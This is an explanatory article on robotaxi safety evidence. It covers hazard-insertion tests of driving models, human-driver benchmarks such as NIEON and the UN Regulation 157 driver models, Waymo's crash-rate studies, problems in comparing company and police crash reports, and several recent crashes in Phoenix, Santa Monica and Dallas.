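| AutoVLA, NAVSIM | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive, NAVSIM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM, NAVSIM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
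| SimWAM, NAVSIM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The Alpamayo models were trained mainly on Nvidia's recordings and the other four on NAVSIM, a public dataset, so the Nvidia rows are the fairer test of Alpamayo. Even in the best result, with a standing pedestrian, 62 per cent of Alpamayo 1.5's plans were unsafe. Some models hardly reacted. When a crossing pedestrian appeared, 34.9 per cent of AutoVLA's plans differed from the original plans by less than 5 cm on average.

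The unavoidable collisions don't explain the poor results. By the braking-distance formula, a car that brakes at once can stop for an object *τ* seconds ahead if *τ* is at least *v*/2*a*. At the test's highest speed (*v* = 40 km/h) and with braking of *a* = 8 m/s², that is 0.7 seconds, or 1 second with a 0.3-second delay. Braking should therefore always have been enough when the object was 1.5 or 2 seconds ahead. When Theodoridis and colleagues excluded the cases in which braking at 8 m/s² could not prevent a collision, the scores barely changed.

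In the collisions that still happened, AutoVLA, ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM reduced the impact speed by less than 2 km/h on average in every setting, and Alpamayo 1.5 by up to 10 km/h.

The Alpamayo models generate a short text about the scene before they plan a path, which helps to locate the fault. For most inserted pedestrians, the text included the pedestrian and the need to slow or stop, but the planned path usually did not include enough braking. Even when the team explicitly instructed the models to stop immediately, both collided in most cases. The text was often wrong about stationary cars, describing them as stationary in only 33 per cent of cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 24 per cent for Alpamayo 2.

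A test on recorded scenes can't show how often a deployed robotaxi would crash. Each model planned once, from a fixed recording, and the team scored the first four seconds of that plan. A moving car replans several times a second, so it might brake on its second or third plan, though every delay uses up stopping distance. People in a recording can't react to what the car does, so the test can't show whether a pedestrian would have jumped back or a driver behind would have hit the braking car. A robotaxi may also have lidar, radar and separate emergency-braking software, which these models lacked. The results are evidence about six published models and a reason to ask robotaxi companies for similar tests of their own software.

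Training for ordinary driving appears to have weakened the models' reactions. Across three released versions of ReCogDrive, each from a later stage of training, the score for ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8. Over the same stages, the improvement for stationary cars two seconds ahead, at speeds below 20 km/h, fell from 10.4 to 4.9 and then 3.3 percentage points. Recordings of normal traffic contain very few emergency stops, so a model can get better at matching those recordings while losing some of its ability to brake hard.

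Theodoridis and colleagues then briefly trained the middle version further on edited scenes. They included harmless objects beside the path so that the model would not learn to brake for every inserted object. Its improvement in the hazard test, averaged over all objects and warning times, rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, while its ordinary driving score fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. In 308 real scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead, altered only in the car's stated speed, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8 to 54.2 per cent. Every training example with a hazard kept the car on its recorded path and changed only its speed, so the extra training covered braking in lane but not swerving.

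## What human driver should the car be measured against, and how is it tested?

Some conflicts leave too little time for any driver to avoid a collision, so an automated car's crash count is hard to interpret on its own. Companies and regulators usually compare the car with a human driver. But human drivers vary widely, and the same person may watch the road closely one minute and read a message the next, so the comparison is unclear unless it specifies which driver and in what state.

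### The average driver and the driver who never looks away

The average human crash rate includes crashes by drivers who are drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone. An automated car could have a lower crash rate on public roads and still respond badly when someone runs a red light.

Measuring a car against an average response is different from measuring it against the average driver. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that a driver who responded with average skill in every conflict would probably crash much less often than the average driver, because real people's performance varies with distraction and impairment.

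A study Waymo released in 2022 uses a stricter benchmark called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". NIEON is a computer model of a sober, alert driver who is already looking at the danger when it develops. Waymo describes this as an ideal state of human driving, and no real driver maintains it all the time.

NIEON's braking increases at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², which stops a car from 35 mph (56 km/h) in about 17 m once braking begins. NIEON can also swerve while braking, with a sideways acceleration of up to 6.4 m/s². Waymo took these values mainly from recordings of human crashes and near-crashes.

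NIEON covers only the last moments before a possible collision. In a simulation, Waymo's software drives until the conflict begins, and NIEON then continues from the same place at the same speed. The comparison isolates the emergency response but doesn't test whether a careful person would have approached more slowly.

### The competent and careful driver of Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways, to reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver could. It includes two computer models of that driver as guidance on which collisions are preventable. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on cut-ins, where a vehicle in the next lane moves in front of the car.

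In the competent and careful driver model, the driver begins to respond when the other vehicle is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, and another 0.75 seconds pass before the brakes come on, for a total response time of 1.15 seconds. After that, the driver brakes only if the time to collision (TTC) is below 2 seconds. With this response time and braking, a car at 35 mph would need about 39 m to stop, the same as for the human in the earlier example, who takes 1.5 seconds to respond.

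The Fuzzy Safety Model predicts where both vehicles are heading and brakes in proportion to the risk. It decelerates at up to 4 m/s² while a risk is developing and up to 6 m/s² when a collision is close.

| | NIEON | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of braking | After a delay that depends on the situation | 1.15 s after the other vehicle leaves the middle of its lane, if TTC is below 2 s | When the predicted paths show a risk |
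| Hardest braking | 8.3 m/s² | 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Build-up of braking | 30 m/s³ | 12.65 m/s³ | 12.65 m/s³ |
| Steering | Yes | No | No |

Olleja's team took 38 near-crashes from a large US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. They removed each driver's braking from the recording and replaced it with the models' responses. With no response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision. The real drivers avoided all of them, but the competent and careful driver model crashed in three. In the events where the model braked, it braked a median of 0.5 seconds later than the human.

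The model braked late because it uses the other vehicle's position but not its sideways speed. Suppose a 1.8 m wide car starts in the middle of a 3.5 m wide lane. If it drifts across at 0.5 m/s, it has only just crossed the line when the model brakes. At 1.5 m/s, it is 1.25 m into the next lane by then. All three crashes involved fast sideways movement.

The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every collision but braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the humans. It braked more than 2 seconds earlier in five events, and in one it braked for a vehicle two lanes away. A driver who braked this early would constantly brake for vehicles that were drifting harmlessly.

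If the benchmark driver brakes too late, an approval test could pass a system that crashes where an ordinary driver would not. If the benchmark brakes too early, the test could count a crash as preventable when no human would have prevented it, and so fail a system that is better than people.

The sample somewhat favours the humans because it left out crashes and events with distracted drivers. But only three of the team's initial 685 events were crashes, and two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, an age group with less experience. Olleja and colleagues think these drivers were probably about average or somewhat worse, which makes it harder to defend a "competent and careful" driver model that responds later than they did.

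### When the clock starts

Researchers used to give response times as fixed numbers. Green's influential 2000 review proposed 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for an event the driver expects, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected one and 1.5 seconds for a surprise. Such numbers work in a laboratory, where a light comes on at a known moment. In traffic, a danger often develops gradually, so the measured response time depends on when the researcher starts timing.

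Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, start timing the driver's response when events first depart from what the driver had reason to expect. For each type of conflict, they define an initial expectation, such as "the van will stop at the red light", and the surprising alternative, "the van will not stop". They then mark when evidence for the alternative first appears and when that evidence becomes clear. The interval between the two is the ramp-up time.

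In the earlier example, the crossing car approaches a red light at 45 mph (72 km/h). Nearly all law-abiding drivers would have begun to brake by 60 m from the line, so a car that hasn't is already surprising. At 40 m, a violation is about as likely as not. If researchers mark the onset at 60 m and the end at 40 m, the ramp-up time is 1 second. A driver on green who brakes when the other car is 30 m from the line has a response time of 1.5 seconds measured from the onset, but only 0.5 seconds if the clock starts at 40 m.

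From recordings of human drivers, the researchers fit a straight line:

response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the ramp-up time is close to zero and the response time close to *a*. When a car edges slowly out of a side road, the ramp-up is long and people take longer to respond. NIEON uses a single response time from this line for each conflict. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo can make the benchmark stricter by lowering *a*, which is similar to choosing a faster group of drivers. A claim that a car is better than NIEON is therefore meaningful only if it gives the value of *a*.

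People mark the onset by hand, following written rules, so two of them may choose slightly different moments. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) instead describes how to calculate surprise from the difference between a road user's predicted and actual behaviour.

### A model of the whole manoeuvre

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, simulated the entire manoeuvre, including the choice between braking and steering, rather than response times alone. Four of the seven authors worked at Waymo and three at Delft University of Technology. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. For a driver, this means keeping up speed, staying in lane and not hitting anything.

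The simulated driver repeats these steps:

- Perception: it estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from how large the vehicle appears and how quickly its image grows. Very slow growth goes unnoticed.
- Prediction: it generates many possible paths for the other vehicle and favours those that follow traffic rules. Once the other driver breaks a rule, this preference weakens.
- Accumulation: as long as the current plan looks likely to end badly, surprise builds up.
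- Replanning: when the total reaches a threshold, the simulated driver compares a limited number of new plans and adopts the best. It may replan several times.

In one run, the simulated driver and the vehicle ahead were both travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when the vehicle ahead braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 seconds to move its foot to the brake, for a response time of 1.4 seconds.

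Schumann and colleagues tuned the model on two kinds of conflict, a vehicle braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested it, with the same settings, on junction data from a driving simulator in Guelph, Canada. There, 52 participants approached a junction on a green light while a car from the right turned into their lane on a red light without yielding. Each participant faced several such conflicts, but the researchers used only the first because participants began to anticipate the danger after that. This left 26 responses for each of two variants.

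In one variant, the other car waited at its stop line and pulled out when the participant was about 4 seconds away. Most participants avoided it. In the other, the car never stopped, and it reached its line when the participant was about 1.5 seconds from the junction. Participants responded faster but often crashed, and about a tenth of them hit the car without any visible reaction. The model showed the same pattern over 96 runs of each variant, and its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones.

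Schumann's team then removed parts of the model to find out which ones caused the crashes. When the simulated driver no longer assumed that others would follow the rules, it responded earlier and avoided nearly every collision at the junction, but it became far too cautious in ordinary traffic. When it acted immediately on each new piece of evidence, without accumulating surprise, it avoided every collision with the car that never stopped. People therefore seem to crash at junctions partly because of habits that make normal driving possible, and a benchmark without those habits would no longer represent a human driver.

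The model still has limits as a benchmark. It uses one set of parameters, so its response times vary less than real people's. The other car in the simulation also never reacts. The junction test covers only one type of conflict, in a simulator where nobody could get hurt.

### Fatal crashes replayed in Chandler

Waymo has compared its software with real drivers by replaying fatal crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, 2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They obtained records for 92 and excluded one because the road had changed. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the remaining 91 without knowing who would use the results.

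The team then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. They left out motorcycles, heavy vehicles and cars with trailers, as well as roads that Waymo had not mapped or that had speed limits above 45 mph. This left 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace, 52 of them initiators and 39 responders.

Waymo's software keeps to the speed limit, so if it started from a speeding driver's position, the conflict would often never happen. The team therefore timed the car's approach so that it and the other road user would still meet if neither reacted. The other road user followed a fixed path and never braked or swerved. The team ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

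| Role of Waymo's software | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score as initiator is less impressive than it looks, because the original drivers had run red lights, drifted off the road or turned across traffic, and software that obeys signals and stays in its lane won't repeat those mistakes. The test also could not include mistakes that only software makes, such as when the Waymo entered traffic on a red light in Dallas.

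The responder results are more informative. The software avoided a crash in all eleven cases involving red-light runners and all ten in which a pedestrian was the initiator. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind. In the four less severe ones, someone turned left across its path at the last moment, and the software reduced its impact speed by 19 to 66 per cent.

In 20 of the 39 responder cases, Waymo's software avoided the collision without an emergency manoeuvre, because it slowed early or kept more distance. Another 16 cases developed into conflicts that required hard braking or steering. In the 2022 study, Scanlon and colleagues ran NIEON on these 16. Waymo's software avoided 12 of the collisions and NIEON avoided 10. Compared with the original crashes, Waymo's software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93 per cent and NIEON by 84 per cent.

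A difference of two collisions is too small to prove that the software is better in general. Still, in all six of NIEON's crashes, Waymo's software either avoided the collision or had a lower injury risk, mainly because it responded earlier. In three of the six, NIEON had not begun to brake or steer before the impact. NIEON's strong performance also suggests that a fully attentive human would have prevented many of these deaths if they had approached the junction with the same caution.

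Waymo built the software, the simulator and NIEON, and its employees wrote both studies. Outsiders can't rerun the simulations. The police records used for the reconstructions varied in quality, and each crash was reconstructed only once, even though a small change in timing can turn a miss into a collision.

The studies are also old for this technology. SAE International listed the NIEON comparison as a technical paper for April 2026, but its figures are the same as in 2022, so it does not test newer software. Waymo's real crash record, which now covers far more driving than it did in 2021, is better evidence of how its current cars perform.

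### The child in Santa Monica

Waymo has also used a model of an attentive human driver to defend its car's performance in a single crash. At about 8.30am on 23 January 2026, one of its cars struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press's summary of the NTSB's preliminary findings, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. The empty car then turned left and hit the girl as she crossed 24th Street at a point away from the junction. Bloomberg's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026) reports that she had run out from behind a double-parked SUV.

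Waymo said its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit her. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). This description of the driver matches NIEON. Waymo's statement included the model's result but not the response time used to calculate it.

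If the car and the human both brake at 8 m/s² from 17 mph, the braking formula gives a rough estimate that the car must start braking about a quarter of a second earlier to hit the girl at 6 mph instead of 14 mph. Software could plausibly have that advantage over a person, but a modest change in the human's assumed response time would remove much of the difference.

The comparison also assumes that the human was driving at 17 mph. If the car took 0.3 seconds to respond, the girl appeared about 5.4 m ahead of it. The same car at 15 mph (24 km/h) would have stopped about half a metre short of her, and so would a human driving at 12 mph (19 km/h), even responding a quarter of a second later. A careful driver who had just passed a school at drop-off time might well have been going that slowly, though plenty of drivers would not. NIEON can't be used to test whether a human would have chosen a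 lower speed, because it always starts from the speed that Waymo's software chose.

Federal investigators are examining both how the car braked and how it approached the scene. NHTSA (2026) opened a preliminary evaluation of whether the car was cautious enough, given the other children, crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) reports that NTSB found that the car detected the girl and braked heavily, and found no evidence of speeding. The site concluded that the car had not behaved recklessly, but a preliminary NTSB report can't support that conclusion because the agency leaves the probable cause to its final report. NTSB is still examining how automated cars anticipate sudden movements by pedestrians.

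### The tests regulators require

Regulation 157 combines simulation with tests on a track. On the track, the car has to follow another vehicle, stop for an obstacle in its lane and cope with cut-ins. It must also respond when the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary one. For cut-ins, the regulation sets a limit that closely resembles the braking formula. If the car is closing on the other vehicle at speed *u*, it must avoid a collision whenever the TTC at the moment the other vehicle crosses into its lane is greater than:

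*u*/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

At a closing speed of 20 mph (32 km/h), the limit is 1.1 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A cut-in with less warning counts as one the system may be unable to avoid, but the system must still try to reduce the harm.

Simulation can cover thousands of combinations of speed and distance that would take too long or be too dangerous to stage on a track. But the other vehicle usually follows a recorded path, as in the Chandler study, and can't react to the automated car.

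Track tests have a different problem, because a cautious car may never reach the emergency that the test is supposed to create. When Waymo put its car through consumer safety tests designed for driver assistance, the car slowed early for parked vehicles and other features of the track. The testers had to change some of the tests to create the intended encounter. They also chose to make some harder, for example by reducing the gap in a cut-in from 7.5 m to 3 m. The car avoided a collision in every test.

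The US has no equivalent approval test for automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards, as it is doing in Santa Monica.

The UN has been preparing a wider regulation that would cover automated driving in general, including on city streets. In January 2026, its working party on automated vehicles approved a draft and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which planned to vote on it in June. The draft would require manufacturers to present a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough. Authorities would then audit the company and test its claims on tracks and public roads.

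The draft keeps the competent and careful human driver as its standard. Regulation 157 has two models of that driver, but they cover only cut-ins, braking by the vehicle ahead and obstacles revealed when that vehicle changes lane. Neither covers a red-light runner or a child who runs out from behind a parked SUV, so a company that wants approval for a city robotaxi will probably have to choose its own benchmark and justify it.

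## What does the crash record on public roads show?

Driver models such as NIEON test how an automated car responds once a conflict has begun. Crash rates also reflect how the car approaches junctions and how often it starts conflicts itself. Calculating these rates requires the number of crashes and the number of miles driven. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo because it publishes the miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel.

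### Waymo's rate and the human rate

The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles. The researchers took Waymo's crash data from the reports that companies must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO), and calculated human crash rates from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. They sorted the crashes into eleven types.

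The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's cars were in 96 per cent fewer of these crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent), and in 91 per cent fewer in which an airbag deployed (76 to 98 per cent).

Obeying traffic signals can't explain a reduction of that size. A two-vehicle junction crash usually has one initiator and one responder, so the average driver plays each role about equally often. A car that never started a conflict but responded no better than average would still be in about half as many crashes as the average driver. To be in only 4 per cent as many, it must also have avoided at least 92 per cent of the crashes in which an average driver would have been the responder, or 74 per cent at the cautious end of the interval. For airbag crashes, the figure is 82 per cent, or 52 per cent at the cautious end. Faster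 reactions, slower approaches and easier routes may each account for some of this.

Waymo's staff wrote the study, and the company has since published newer figures without peer review. EVwire reports Waymo's results for more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026. Waymo gives the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, and the other columns are calculated from these. The ranges are rough 95% intervals that account only for random variation in Waymo's own crash count.

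| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 94% | 82 to 99% |
| Airbag deployment | 373 | 67 | 82% | 77 to 86% |
| Any injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

In March 2026, Waymo's data page showed 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 85 per cent fewer that injured cyclists and 81 per cent fewer that injured motorcyclists.

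Results for single cities are weaker evidence. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. A driver with the human crash rate would also have had none over the same distance about 30 per cent of the time. Waymo's 94 per cent reduction in airbag crashes there is better evidence because these crashes are more common.

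### Why company and police reports are hard to compare

In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study that has not yet been peer reviewed, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently checked Waymo's crash record. Much of their work went into making the two sets of crashes comparable.

Until June 2025, the SGO required companies to report almost any contact, even when a car scraped its underside turning into a car park. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. By one estimate that Teoh and colleagues cite, more than half of US crashes in 2019 went unreported, as did about a third of injury crashes. Damage costs don't give a fair comparison either, because a light knock can break an expensive sensor on an automated car.

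Kusano's team dealt with this by adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total and by concentrating on more serious outcomes, which people are more likely to report. Teoh's team instead read the companies' descriptions of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no costly sensors or famous company name. At least two of the three authors had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

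The analysis started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. Excluding those on private property, those in which the automation was not engaged and those that were not really crashes left 736 with usable descriptions. Only 22 per cent of these, including doubtful cases, were serious enough to be police-reportable.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 per cent. Judging which crashes people would report is subjective, but the researchers would have had to count about 203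 crashes instead of 64 for Waymo to match the human rate.

In the same study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40 per cent less often. Unexpected braking, like that of Zoox's cars before two motorcycles hit them, may have caused some of the crashes in which Waymo's cars were hit from behind, but not enough to push the rate above the human one.

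The difference between Waymo's crash rate and the human rate varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, on a small sample. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent police reporting. If police record fewer of the minor crashes in one city, the human rate there will look lower, which makes the automated cars look worse by comparison. Dense traffic could have a similar effect, and the published rates don't separate the two.

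Empty cars complicate any comparison of injuries, because a robotaxi often travels to its next passenger with nobody inside, while a human-driven car always carries at least a driver. In a single-author preprint, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe driverless crashes, 14 per cent of those with an empty car injured someone, compared with 44 per cent of those with people aboard and 66 per cent of similar crashes of human-driven cars. Jang estimated that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity. Part of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes therefore probably comes from empty cars. The airbag figures depend less on who is inside, so they are more useful to someone deciding whether to ride in a Waymo.

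Waymo's cars are newer than the average car on the road. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles in which this made little difference. Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than human-driven cars of all ages. Compared with only the latest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance, they had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injuries.

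### Companies other than Waymo

IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all other companies except Waymo between 2021 and 2024. The counts include crashes during test drives with a person at the wheel. We can't tell which company's cars are safer without knowing how many miles each company drove, because ten crashes over 1 million miles is 20 times the rate of ten crashes over 20 million.

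The Waymo rates can't be used to estimate other companies' rates either. Tesla began carrying passengers in robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, after the period IIHS studied. Its cars rely on cameras, while Waymo's also use lidar and radar. The SGO covers only crashes in the US, so these studies exclude the robotaxi services that Chinese companies run in China.

Crash counts without mileage can also make a company's cars look more dangerous than they are. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes on California's crash dashboard between the start of 2026 and 19 November. A company that does most of the driverless driving in a state will tend to be in most of the crashes, even if its cars drive well.

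Jang compared types of crash instead of crash rates, so the study didn't need mileage data. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Excluding Waymo's cars, the figure was 14, but the sample was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 45. This is some evidence that other companies' cars also rarely run into the vehicle ahead, but it doesn't show how often they crash.

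### Which kinds of crash happen

In February 2026, NHTSA published a breakdown of crashes in which an ADS had been engaged in the 30 seconds beforehand. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, sorted 1,437 crashes of light vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025:

| Crash type | Share |
|---|---|
| Rear-end | 31% |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 21% |
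| Reversing and miscellaneous | 20% |
| Forward impact with no other driver involved | 10% |
| Sideswipe, opposite direction | 6% |
| Straight crossing paths | 4% |
| One vehicle turns across the other's path | 3% |
| One vehicle turns into the other's path | 2% |
| Head-on | 1% |
| Vehicle leaves the road | 2% |

In most of the common crash types, another vehicle hit the automated car. This was the case in 94 per cent of same-direction sideswipes and 95 per cent of reversing crashes. In about three-quarters of the sideswipes involving a driverless car, the car was stopped, parked or picking up a passenger. Some of these happened because a passenger opened a door in front of a passing vehicle. The forward impacts were mostly with objects such as debris, hanging chains and gate arms.

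When someone runs a red light, the two vehicles are usually on straight crossing paths, a pattern that fits about 57 crashes in four years. Some of these probably happened at stop signs, and the count misses red-light runners who hit a turning car. The 4 per cent share understates the importance of red-light running because the total includes so many scrapes. Teoh's team judged 72 per cent of side-on collisions to be police-reportable, compared with 11 per cent of same-direction sideswipes and 7 per cent of reversing crashes. If 72 per cent of NHTSA's crossing-path crashes were police-reportable, and 22 per cent of all its crashes were, crossing-path crashes would make up about 13 per cent of the reportable ones. This is a rough estimate because the two datasets use different categories and dates.

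Jang compared the mix of crash types for driverless cars with that in a national sample of human drivers' crashes. Jang used a large language model to classify the companies' crash descriptions because reading thousands of them by hand takes too long. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across the other's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Jang couldn't directly check the model's accuracy for this crash type, and a cruder test based on the recorded movements gave a less consistent result.

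The more useful finding is that the automated cars were stationary at impact more often than human-driven vehicles. In crashes on straight crossing paths, 20 per cent of the automated cars were stationary, compared with 0.4 per cent of human-driven vehicles in the same position. In crashes where one vehicle turned into the other's path, the figures were 42 and 5 per cent. Some of the automated cars may have braked to a stop before the other vehicle arrived, while others may already have been waiting. As the earlier braking example showed, a car that slows or stops may still be in the other vehicle's way.

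### What the car could do when someone else began the conflict

On 16 November 2026, a truck travelling at high speed crashed into two Waymos stopped at a junction near downtown Phoenix. The crash involved four vehicles and sent three people to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. Phoenix police said speed appeared to be a factor.

A stopped car trying to escape a crash needs about 2 seconds to move forward by its own length of 4.5 m, assuming a 0.3-second delay and acceleration of 3 m/s². A truck at 50 mph (80 km/h) covers about 45 m in that time. From 45 m away, the truck driver could still stop by braking at 5.6 m/s², so the waiting car would have to move before a crash was certain, often into cross traffic or the vehicle ahead. Staying put is usually the sensible choice, even though it sometimes ends in a crash.

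Similar crashes happen when one vehicle hits another and pushes it into a waiting car. According to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*, Waymo said its car was stopped at a traffic light in Miami on 22 November when another vehicle hit a police car and pushed it into the Waymo. One person from the Waymo went to hospital.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 January 2026 may belong in the same group. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *2 Waymo's involved in multi-vehicle collision in Tempe, suspected DUI driver arrested*, police say a driver heading east on Baseline Road ran a red light and hit a car going north on green. Both vehicles slid northeast into the driver's sides of two Waymos. Everyone injured was in the car that had the green light, and the one Waymo passenger reported no injuries. From the description, the Waymos could have been waiting at the red light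 to go west or leaving the junction to the north. They could have done very little if they were waiting, but earlier braking or acceleration might have helped if they were moving.

The Machine Record reproduces Waymo's description, from NHTSA's crash data, of a crash in Atlanta in October 2026. A car travelling north at high speed entered a junction and hit an SUV. Both vehicles hit the kerb and a wall, and the car then crossed the road into the lane of a southbound Waymo. The Waymo had time to brake and stopped in its lane, but the car hit its front left side. Two people in the other car reported serious injuries.

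Stopping reduced the impact speed because the two vehicles were travelling in roughly opposite directions. If both had been doing 30 mph, it would have cut the closing speed from 60 to 30 mph. Stopping could not prevent the collision, because the other car was still coming. A swerve might have, but the description doesn't include the distances or what was beside the Waymo.

The hardest of these crashes to judge happened in Dallas in April 2026. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14813* (2026), also from NHTSA's data, describes an automated Avride test car with a safety driver on board. The car entered a junction on a yellow light at 29 mph (47 km/h) and was going straight through when a car from the right ran a red light and hit its side. Both vehicles needed a tow. Avride first reported minor injuries, then corrected this to none.

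Entering on yellow may have been reasonable. At 29 mph, a car needs about 32 m to stop with ordinary braking of 3 m/s², so driving on was the normal choice if the light changed when the car was closer than that. An emergency stop would have taken only about 14 m. The description contains no mention of braking, of when Avride's software detected the other car, or of whether anything blocked the software's view of it. It is therefore unclear whether the software could have prevented the collision.

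### What the rates leave out

Crash rates don't include the collisions that a car avoided. Suppose two fleets drive the same distance and each has ten crashes with red-light runners. If one fleet met 1,000 red-light runners who would have hit it unless it reacted, and the other met 20 because it drove at quieter times or on quieter roads, the first avoided 99 per cent of the collisions and the second avoided half. Researchers would need to count conflicts as well as crashes to see this difference. Companies' sensor recordings could supply the count of conflicts, and reconstructed crashes such as those from Chandler offer a partial substitute.

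Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm comparison. Teoh's team found none in the SGO reports they studied, up to the end of 2024. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate for human drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average about 0.6 deaths over the 50 million driverless miles Waymo covered in that period, and would also have had none about half the time.

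The lower the true death rate of automated cars, the fewer miles are needed to show that it is below the human rate. If it is 80 per cent lower, about 450 million miles should be enough. In March 2026, Waymo reported a pace of just over 4 million miles a week, at which it would reach that total in spring 2027. If the true rate is only 20 per cent lower, about 6 billion miles would be needed, which would take nearly 30 years at the same pace. These estimates use the average human death rate for all US roads, which may differ from the rate on city streets.

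Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, according to the department's statement in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

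The rates also don't show who was at fault, because they count a car that runs a red light the same way as the car it hits. Insurance claims are a better guide to fault, because liability insurers normally pay only when their customer is legally responsible. Teoh's team judged from the crash descriptions that automated cars were rarely the main contributor. But the companies write those descriptions, and their wording can affect how others interpret them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Using the companies' descriptions of the same crashes, Jang's language model classified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven, even though its instructions were to ignore blame and consider only how the vehicles had touched.

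## How quickly can a person take over?

Waymo's published crash rates cover trips on which nobody inside the car could intervene. A person may have to take control in a test car with a safety driver, a private car with Level 2 assistance, or a Level 3 car that has reached its limits. Researchers call this a takeover. A takeover request is the system's signal that the person must resume driving, usually a sound and a dashboard message. The time budget is the number of seconds from that request, or from a visible system failure, to impact.

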